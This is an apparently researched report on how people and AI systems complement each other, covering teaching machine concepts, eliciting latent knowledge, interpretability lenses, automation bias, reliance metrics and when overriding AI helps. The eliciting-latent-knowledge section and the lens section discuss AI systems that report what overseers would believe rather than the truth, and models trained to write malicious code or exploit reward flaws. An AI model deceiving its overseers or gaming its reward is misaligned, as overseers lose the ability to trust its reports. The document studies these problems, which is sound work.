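A tutor has to know what its pupil finds difficult. AlphaZero's training didn't require it to represent this, because it learned by playing opponents as strong as itself. In one drawn endgame, it made a pawn move that forced the draw at once. A grandmaster objected that other moves also led to a draw but gave the opponent a chance to make a mistake. AlphaZero treated these moves as equal because they all lead to the same result under perfect play.

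A second network is an imperfect substitute for a human student. All 13 concepts in the grandmaster study had passed the test with a network student, but players improved on only eight. The numbers are small, but Schut and colleagues also note that teaching a network may differ from teaching people.

The patients that GPT-4o simulated for Bean and colleagues did far better than the human participants, and their results barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Language models have read a great deal about people's mistakes, but that may not be enough for them to predict where people will struggle. A tutor with this weakness would overestimate how much a pupil had understood and move on too early.

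### New words for machine concepts

It is awkward to discuss an idea that has no name. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 that people and models should create new words, or neologisms, for concepts that one side has and the other lacks. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, so researchers can add a word by adding a new list. They train only those numbers, using examples of the concept. People can then use the word in a prompt like any other.

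Kim and colleagues give the example of a word for answers that a model rates as good, which may not be the ones people would call good. A person could use the word to ask the model for such an answer, compare it with an ordinary one, and ask about the difference. A word for one of AlphaZero's concepts would let a player ask whether that concept applies to a new position.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim first demonstrated the method with new words for the length and variety of a model's answers. People already have both concepts, so the demonstration shows that they can use a new word to control a model, but not that the word can teach them something new. A name alone also doesn't explain a concept, since a player who hears that Qc1 is an example of "super_chess_37" still has to learn from more examples what the term covers, as the grandmasters did.

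### Eliciting latent knowledge

All these methods assume that the model's account of what it knows is honest. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center explained why training may not produce an honest one, a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge.

In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It controls the locks and alarms, and predicts what the cameras will show. The system may have information that the cameras miss, such as whether a thief has tampered with one of them. Its developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the system's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

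The developers train the reporter on cases where they know the answer, or think they do. Two very different reporters could do well on these cases. A direct translator would report what the system knows, while a human simulator would report what it predicts a person would believe after watching the footage.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Answer a person would give | Direct translator | Human simulator |
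|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters are always right on the first two rows, so training on more cases like those can't favour one over the other. They differ only on the third row, where the developers most need the truth. If the developers have been fooled in cases like this, adding them to the training data makes matters worse, because the developers label them "yes" and training then penalises the honest answer.

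Developers could try to make training favour the translator, for example by preferring simpler or faster reporters. But the simulator might be the simpler one, because the system's own concepts may be very different from people's and hard to translate. Christiano, Cotra and Xu examined several such remedies and described how training could still produce a simulator under each one. Their argument shows that these methods can't guarantee an honest reporter, but not how often real training would produce a dishonest one.

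Wen and colleagues found a related failure in practice. Training on evaluators' approval made models better at getting wrong answers approved. But the vault problem requires a model that knows the right answers, and nobody showed that these models did.

The same difficulty applies to probes, because researchers train and test them on cases with known answers. A probe that detects a collapsed lung on labelled X-rays could be tracking what a radiologist would say about the film, and the two differ only on films that radiologists misread. Schut and colleagues avoided human labels by using the rankings from AlphaZero's own search. Chess also has an outside check, since a bad plan eventually loses games. Many other fields have no such check, or have one that comes too late.

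### Which representations a model can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) investigates which internal representations a language model can put into words. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied its Claude models. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), makes a comparison with people, who can describe a plan for a shopping trip but not the processing that adjusts their posture.

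Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later in the text. A small change in the activations *h* at one layer alters the activations at the last layer, which determine the next word. The lens averages this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(last layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

Multiplying *h* by *J*, and then by the matrix that the model normally uses to choose words, gives a score for each token. Using an average picks out representations that the model could express in words in many contexts, not only those it expresses in one. Each token has its own direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean what a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can represent together.

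The lens can reveal steps that never appear in the text. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

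J-space makes up only a small part of a model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues split the representations of various concepts into a part inside J-space, which accounted for about 6 to 7 percent of the variation, and a part outside it. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the part inside J-space with another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Replacing the much larger part outside J-space did so in 5 percent of trials, and even that effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering J-space.

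A model can also use information that it doesn't place in J-space until someone asks about it. In passages with lines of even length, Claude broke new lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. While it continued the text, the lens showed no numbers. When asked how long the lines were, Claude answered 46 for one passage, and numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but didn't change where Claude broke its lines. A question can therefore bring information into a form that the model can report, but the user has to know what to ask.

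The lens doesn't solve the problem of machine-only knowledge, because it describes activations using tokens the model already has. If a concept has no word, the lens can show only related familiar words, or nothing. Even concepts that need several tokens are hard for the basic version to capture. Finding an idea like the one behind Qc1 would still require a new word or a search like that of Schut and colleagues.

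The lens helps more with honesty. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick", and in one trained to exploit flaws in its reward, it showed "reward" and "bias". Models can sometimes also report a state that a human simulator couldn't infer from the conversation. The researchers told a model that they might have planted a thought in its activations, and began its reply for it with a claim to have detected one. While the model read the prompt, they added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to its activations. It named the planted concept in most trials.

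But the researchers could check this answer because they had chosen the word themselves, whereas nobody in the vault example knows that the photograph is there. The lens also lists words rather than claims, so if it showed "diamond" and "safe", a developer couldn't tell whether the system represented that the diamond was safe or that a viewer would think it was.

Training can also change what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space. Removing those words from J-space undid most of the improvement. If developers reward a model for reports that people find believable, its J-space might shift towards those reports, which would make the lens a less independent check on them.

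## Relying on AI advice too much and too little

Users can reject a model's correct answer even when they understand it, and they can accept a wrong one. Both failures happen at the fourth of the five points between a model and a decision, where the person decides how much weight to give the answer.

### Automation bias and related tendencies

Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *Black Box Warning* describes errors of commission in a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of the cases, and in 10 percent this led to unnecessary drugs. The emergency doctor makes an error of omission if she never looks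 at a film because the model left it at the bottom of the queue.

Complacency is monitoring a system too little because it seems reliable. This lapse of attention mostly leads to omissions, whereas a person can show automation bias even while paying attention to the recommendation. Anchoring is the influence of the first judgement a person sees. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. A colleague's opinion can have the same effect, so anchoring isn't specific to advice from machines.

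Algorithm aversion has the opposite effect, leading people to reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Other researchers have found that people prefer algorithmic advice on structured tasks, so aversion is not universal. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warns hospitals about both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

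It is rarely possible to tell from one wrong decision which tendency caused it. If the doctor accepts a false "no pneumothorax", she may have stopped paying attention, the model's answer may have influenced how she read the film, or she may have doubted what she saw. The remedies differ. Reading the film before seeing the model's answer would help if the answer influenced her reading, but would do little if she doubted what she saw.

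### Trust and reliance

In a 2004 paper on automation that later work still builds on, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help people achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, so a doctor relies on an AI model if she acts on its answer, whether or not she trusts it. She may follow a model she distrusts because no radiologist is on duty, or reject one answer from a model she generally trusts.

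Researchers can't tell how much people rely on an AI just by asking how much they trust it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed it, so the ratings accounted for about 18 percent of the variation. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

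Lee and See distinguish the calibration of trust, which is how well trust matches what the system can do, from its resolution, which is how closely trust follows differences in the system's ability. A doctor who trusts a model equally on every X-ray may have the right amount of trust on average but no resolution.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

On a yes-or-no question, there are four possible outcomes.

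| | Person follows the AI | Person rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Counting these outcomes is harder than it looks. If the doctor and the model both see a collapsed lung, her final answer doesn't show whether she relied on the model or on herself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer, show them the advice, and let them answer again. They discard the cases in which the first answer already agreed with the AI. The remaining cases give two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out as formulas:

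relative AI reliance = correct switches to the AI's answer / cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = correct refusals to switch / cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

Suppose three doctors each read the same 100 films. Before seeing the model's advice, each doctor is right on 70, and the model is right on 80. Each doctor and the model are both right on 60 films and both wrong on 10. Only the model is right on 20 films, and only the doctor is right on the other 10. The doctors change their answers only when the model disagrees with them.

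| Doctor | Correct switches, out of 20 | Correct refusals, out of 10 | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 80% |
| B | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 80% |
| C | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 80% |

All three doctors end up as accurate as the model alone, ten points above their own unaided accuracy. Doctor C copies the model every time. Doctor A nearly always does, and gives up eight correct diagnoses of her own as a result. Doctor B keeps most of her correct diagnoses but rejects eight correct ones from the model. If the doctors had always known when to follow the model and when to trust themselves, their accuracy would have been 90 percent.

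Including cases where the doctor and the model already agreed would hide much of this. Doctor A accepts 78 of the model's 80 correct answers, but she had reached 60 of them without help, so most of those acceptances don't show how well she uses advice.

The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. An experimenter who reported only relative AI reliance would therefore have recommended the examples. Both estimates were very uncertain, with ranges of 0.3 to 32.9 percent for the increase and 1.0 to 24.6 percent for the decrease.

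This design may understate how much people rely on AI at work, because answering first commits them to a view. At work, the advice is often on the screen before they have thought about the case.

### Physicians given wrong advice

The best-known medical evidence of over-reliance is a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

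| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The 60-point drop for inexperienced readers overstates the harm, though, because it is measured against films on which the AI gave them the right answer. Without help, some of those readers would have made mistakes on both sets. The experiment shows how strongly a suggestion influences readers, but it doesn't measure how many correct first impressions the suggestions overturned.

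Language models have a similar effect on physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the others.

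These averages include three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the planted errors didn't lower scores on those three, the loss on the faulty cases was about twice the average loss, or 28 points of the reasoning score. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians do worse with an assistant that gives faulty advice in half the cases than with no assistant.

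In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, 223 health professionals made simulated diagnoses, and wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy below its unaided level. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this figure must be an odds ratio unless fewer than one in ten unaided decisions were accurate. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

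### Radiologists who gave AI predictions the wrong weight

Physicians can also give an AI's advice too little weight. In 2023 Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues had radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not consistently do so. The researchers compared how much the radiologists changed their estimates with how much the evidence justified, and found that on average they gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. The radiologists also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, even though its predictions were based on the same X-rays.

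A calculation with odds shows the effect of giving an AI's evidence too little weight. Suppose a collapsed lung is as likely as not before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist's reading favors a collapse by 4 to 1, so she puts the probability at 80 percent. The AI's evidence favors no collapse by 16 to 1. If the two are independent, she should multiply her odds by 1/16, which gives 1 to 4, or 20 percent. If she counts the AI's evidence at half strength, she multiplies by only 1/4 (the square root of 1/16) and ends at 50 percent, which is still too high.

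Now suppose the AI agrees with her and its evidence is also 4 to 1. If that evidence is independent of hers, her odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. But if she and the AI have both reacted to the same faint line near the top of the lung, its agreement adds little evidence, and she should stay close to 80 percent. A radiologist who ignores this overlap becomes too confident and may skip a second scan. Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios don't measure this mistake because they exclude cases where the person and the AI agree.

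The same person can therefore rely too little on an AI that contradicts her and too much on one that confirms her view. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found slight evidence of this overreliance among trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, they often said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

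### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call adopting an AI's answer without critically evaluating it "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands a particular task to a tool, such as a calculator, but still directs the reasoning. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total, using seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

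Participants with AI access could ask GPT-4o questions while working on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on a random half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, always with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the assistant, which they did on a little over half of the puzzles. People working alone got 45.8 percent right. Those with the assistant got 71.0 percent right when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was faulty. When they consulted it and received a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 79.8 percent of the time. Their average confidence in their answers was 77 percent, compared with 65 percent for people working alone, even though half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People who said they trusted AI more followed faulty answers more often, and people who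 scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

The 79.8 percent figure overstates the assistant's influence. The faulty answer was the one that people tend to think of by themselves, so many participants who "followed" the AI would have given it anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the assistant's effect. If the assistant affected only the 53 percent of puzzles with faulty advice on which people consulted it, the loss was about 27 correct answers per 100 consultations. That is a large loss, but it accounts for only about a third of the 80 wrong answers that people adopted.

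In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3 percent of the faulty answers they received, compared with 20.0 percent for participants without money or feedback.

| Condition | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy with AI overall |
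|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that the bonus and feedback reduced surrender without removing it. Their figures also suggest that much of the improvement had little to do with the AI, because accuracy rose even more among people without it. Faulty answers lowered accuracy by 12 points relative to working alone in the first row and by 19 in the second. Accuracy without AI was measured on a single puzzle per person, so this difference is uncertain, but there is no sign that the harm shrank.

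### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to make people answer before they see the advice. This prevents anchoring and gives them an answer of their own to compare with the model's. But it takes as much effort as working without AI, so a hospital that adopted the model to save time would save none. It may also encourage people to defend their first answer, which would make under-reliance worse.

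Having people answer before they see the AI's advice is one of several designs that psychologists call cognitive forcing, because they interrupt a quick response. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people, who either made an initial decision, waited for the AI's answer, or saw it only on request. Taken together, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the most effective designs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to AI-written plans, comparing prompts that make users examine a plan's assumptions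 with "what if" questions.

The evidence for training is weaker. All the physicians in the 2025 trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show how much the course helped.

People who get a general warning learn that a system makes mistakes but not where it makes them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. A warning that reduced reliance on the system could also lower accuracy. Suppose a warning makes Doctor A reject half of the model's answers that she would otherwise have adopted against her own first view, but doesn't help her tell right answers from wrong ones.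 She recovers 4 correct diagnoses but loses 9, and her accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent.

An accurate warning about the particular case avoids this problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians saw six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a rating and traffic light averaged from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. They may have done better because they had more information from the three extra models, not because they scrutinised the advice more closely. The traffic light also requires extra computation for every case, and it would show green for any mistake that all the models share.

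Explaining the AI's advice, another common suggestion, did not clearly help people reject wrong advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). They rejected 40.0 percent of it without an explanation and 37.7 percent with one, a difference that could be due to chance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, which is meant to reduce under-reliance without persuading people who already trust the system too much.

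### When deferring is rational

A person who follows AI advice that turns out to be wrong may still have made the best decision available, so over-reliance is not always the mistake in thinking that the word "bias" implies. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors are random and nobody can detect them, people will be right most often if they always follow an AI that is more accurate than they are and never follow one that is less accurate.

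*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when the person and the AI disagree. It compares this with how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would choose the AI's answer. A person over-relies if they choose it more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-relies if they choose it less often.

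The three doctors disagree with the model on 30 films. If the films contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the ideal reader sides with the model on 20 of the 30 and reaches 90 percent accuracy. Doctor A over-relies on the model by siding with it on 26, and Doctor B under-relies by siding with it on 14. Guo and colleagues divide each doctor's loss in two by calculating how well she would have done if she had sided with the model equally often, but on the best possible films. Both would have reached 84 percent. Each doctor therefore loses six points by siding with the model too often or too seldom, and four by siding with it on the wrong films.

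If the films don't contain that information, Doctor C can do no better than follow the model every time, which gives 80 percent accuracy. By the usual definition she has over-relied ten times, but she has made no avoidable mistake.

The earlier calculation of when it pays to check an explanation assumed that checks are never wrong. To allow for mistakes, keep *e* for the share of the AI's answers that are wrong and *k* for the cost of a check. Let *d* be the share of errors that a check catches, *f* the share of correct answers that it spoils, and *L* the cost of a wrong decision. Checking is worthwhile if

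[*e* × *d* − (1 − *e*) × *f*] × *L* > *k*

Suppose the AI is wrong one time in 20, and a check corrects half of its errors but changes 2 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones. Checking then lowers the error rate by 0.025 − 0.019, or 0.006. A one-minute check is therefore worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong decision is worth more than about 167 minutes. Avoiding a missed pneumothorax easily meets that threshold, but avoiding a bad restaurant recommendation usually doesn't. Shaw and Nave say that surrender "is not inherently irrational" and may be the best choice when the system is statistically superior.

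In their first experiment, participants working alone scored 45.8 percent, and copying the assistant every time would have scored 50 percent. Participants with the assistant averaged about 51 percent, so using it didn't leave them worse off. The medical trials also made errors far more common than physicians had reason to expect. Physicians used to a model that usually gives sensible answers wouldn't expect three of six recommendations to be wrong, and Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

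Some evidence fits both careless users and users who sensibly save their effort for cases where checking is easy or they have reason to doubt the system. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in an AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

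Researchers can tell the two accounts apart by studying situations where they predict different behaviour. Someone who defers to save effort should check more when errors matter more, when checking gets easier, or when the system proves unreliable. People did roughly this in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, rejecting twice as many faulty answers when they received a bonus and feedback. A rational user should also never ignore contrary evidence that is already in view or takes seconds to get. Anyone can test the answer of 10 cents by adding up the two prices, which come to $1.20. Yet even with the bonus and feedback, people who consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer adopted it 57.9 percent of the time. This is better evidence of a bias than the mammogram result, because a radiologist can't verify a rating with a simple sum. Still, a 20-cent bonus may not have justified much thought.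 The chest X-ray result also points to a bias, if the clinicians believed the warning and could read the films well enough to do without the advice.

A more decisive experiment would record people's first answers and whether they look at the film again before accepting the advice. It would also let them learn the system's true error rate over many cases and vary how long it takes to check the advice. If people kept adopting wrong answers even when a glance would have shown they were wrong and errors had serious consequences, saving effort would no longer explain why.

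## When overriding an AI raises or lowers accuracy

Overriding an AI sometimes corrects a mistake and sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Which happens more often depends partly on the AI's accuracy, because a more accurate AI leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that a person could wrongly change. The same reviewer can therefore raise accuracy when working with one AI and lower it when working with a more accurate one.

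### The break-even point

Four numbers determine the effect on accuracy:

- *a* is the AI's accuracy;
- *r* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer overrides;
- *w* is the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer overrides;
- *c* is the share of those overridden wrong answers that the reviewer replaces with the right one.

The final answer is right if the AI was right and the reviewer left its answer alone, or if the AI was wrong and the reviewer corrected it:

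combined accuracy = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*wc*

Review raises accuracy only if the share of cases corrected is larger than the share spoiled:

(1 − *a*)*wc* > *ar*

This is the earlier condition for when checking is worthwhile, without the effort of checking. The formula assumes that overriding a right answer always produces a wrong one. That is true of yes-or-no questions. But if two drugs would both cure a patient, a doctor can replace one right answer with another, so the formula overstates the harm from overriding.

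Suppose a reviewer overrides 5 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, and finds the right answer in 80 percent of the latter. Out of 1,000 answers from a system that is 70 percent accurate, she corrects 96 of the 300 wrong ones and spoils 35 of the 700 right ones. Accuracy rises to 76.1 percent. A 95 percent system gives her only 50 wrong answers, of which she corrects 16, and 950 right ones, of which she spoils about 48. Accuracy falls to 91.9 percent. She breaks even when

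*a* = *wc* / (*wc* + *r*) = 0.32 / 0.37, or about 86.5 percent.

To improve the 95 percent system without catching more errors, she would have to override fewer than about one in 60 of its right answers. For a 99 percent system, the limit is about one in 310.

Doctor B, who kept most of her own correct diagnoses in the earlier example, overrides 10 percent of the model's right answers and corrects 40 percent of its wrong ones. Her break-even point is 80 percent, the same as the model's accuracy, so her overrides neither raise nor lower accuracy overall. If the model improved to 90 percent and she kept overriding at the same rates, the two together would reach only 85 percent.

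Measurements of *r* and *w* from real reviewers are close to these. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of a language-model system that judges teaching videos, and experts then checked it. The experts objected to 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct outputs. If every objection to a planted error had led to a correct replacement, their break-even point would have been about 81 percent. If only four in five had, it would have been 78 percent.

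Noticing an error does little good if the reviewer can't correct it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates staff and an AI checking payments in an American food-benefit programme. In the simulation, failed corrections did more damage than errors the AI missed, because staff could still find a missed error in an ordinary review. Staff did not review a flagged case again, and the failed correction had already used up their time.

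An organisation can also test its reviewers without knowing *r* and *w*, by looking only at the cases where they overrode the AI. Review helps if the reviewers were right more often than the AI in those cases. By this test, participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues should have deferred to the model, because when they disagreed with it, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time.

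### A better AI with the same reviewer

People might override an AI less often as it improves, which would protect its right answers. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested this with 373 people who judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each person read ten accounts with verdicts from a fictitious AI, which was right 54 percent of the time for one group and 89 percent for the other.

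People followed the more accurate AI more closely, but their judgements were still less accurate than its verdicts. With the weak AI, their judgements were no real improvement on its verdicts. People also departed further from a verdict when the AI was more confident, especially when it classified an account as a lie. This may partly reflect the scale, since a verdict near one end leaves more room to depart from it. Loconte and colleagues also found that participants overrated their own ability to detect lies, and they suggest that people hesitate to accuse someone of lying. In an earlier experiment they describe, a program alone classified 69 percent of statements correctly, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

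A reviewer who knows the error rate might not check at all when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 5.5 when it reviewed drafts by other AI systems. In 96 percent of reviews it looked up either all nine facts or none, and it switched from none to all at an error rate of 2 to 5 percent, near the point where checking became worthwhile. When a system is very accurate, such a reviewer leaves its accuracy unchanged.

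*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so *w* can fall as the AI improves and its errors become rarer. If *w* fell from 40 to 20 percent in the first example while *r* stayed at 5 percent, the break-even point would drop from 86.5 to 76 percent. The reviewer would then start to do harm at a lower level of AI accuracy than the original rates suggest.

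### Tasks with many steps

An AI agent may take many steps to finish a task, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 20 right with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 81.8 percent.

Now a reviewer approves every step. She repairs half of the mistakes but spoils 0.5 percent of the correct steps, so each step is right with probability

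0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.99005

Over 20 steps, this gives a success rate of 81.9 percent. The reviewer has made 20 decisions per task to raise that rate by about a tenth of a percentage point. If she had spoiled no correct steps, it would have risen to 90.5 percent, and if she had spoiled 1 percent of them, it would have fallen to 74.1 percent.

In theory, reviewing only the finished task works much better. A reviewer with the same two rates would raise success to 90.5 percent, because nearly one task in five is wrong, compared with one step in 100. In practice, she would probably repair fewer mistakes, because they are harder to find in a large finished task. Some steps, such as sending a payment, also cannot be undone.

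Treating mistakes as independent is a simplification, but a fairly realistic one. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which AI agents' success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, as it would if every stretch of work carried the same risk of failure.

### When some errors cost more

A hospital would accept many false alarms to avoid missing one collapsed lung, so accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of a reviewer's value. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung. A model misses 10 of these and reports 40 that aren't there, which makes it 95 percent accurate. A doctor reviewing the model's answers corrects 32 percent of each kind of error and wrongly changes 5 percent of each kind of correct answer.

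| | Model alone | Model and doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed collapsed lungs | 10 | 8.8 |
| False alarms | 40 | 72.7 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 91.9% |

The doctor prevents 1.2 misses but adds about 33 false alarms, so her review is worthwhile if a miss does more than 27 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the hospital let her override only the model's negative answers, she would prevent 3.2 misses and add 45.5 false alarms, and a miss would have to be only about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify her review.

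To apply this, the hospital needs to compare the two harms and measure the reviewer's rates for each kind of error. A single average can mislead because the rates can differ. For example, the experts who checked *EduPanel* caught 51 percent of its planted false positives but only 40 percent of its false negatives.

### Mistakes that people and AI share

The override formula accounts for shared mistakes only if *w* and *c* come from cases the AI got wrong. Suppose a hospital knows that its AI is right on 90 percent of films and its reviewer, working alone, on 80 percent. In 100 films, the AI would get 10 wrong, and if their errors were independent, the reviewer would be right on 8 of those 10. But if the same films are hard for both, she might be right on only 3, and she couldn't correct the other 7 however much she trusted the AI or herself.

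Showing people an AI's answer can lead them to make the same mistakes as the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI had got right. On the 76 it had got wrong, where a correction would have been useful, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been chance.

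Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, work out mathematically how overlapping information affects people who use AI advice. They define the value of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that it makes possible. The value that an AI adds for a particular person is

value of the AI's and the person's information together − value of the person's information

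Advice from an accurate AI can add almost no value if the person already has the same evidence. People may also use the advice badly, and if they lose more by doing so than the advice adds, they do worse with the AI than without it. Amin and colleagues study people who treat the AI as an independent source when it isn't, like the radiologists who treated its predictions as a second opinion even though they were based on the same X-ray.

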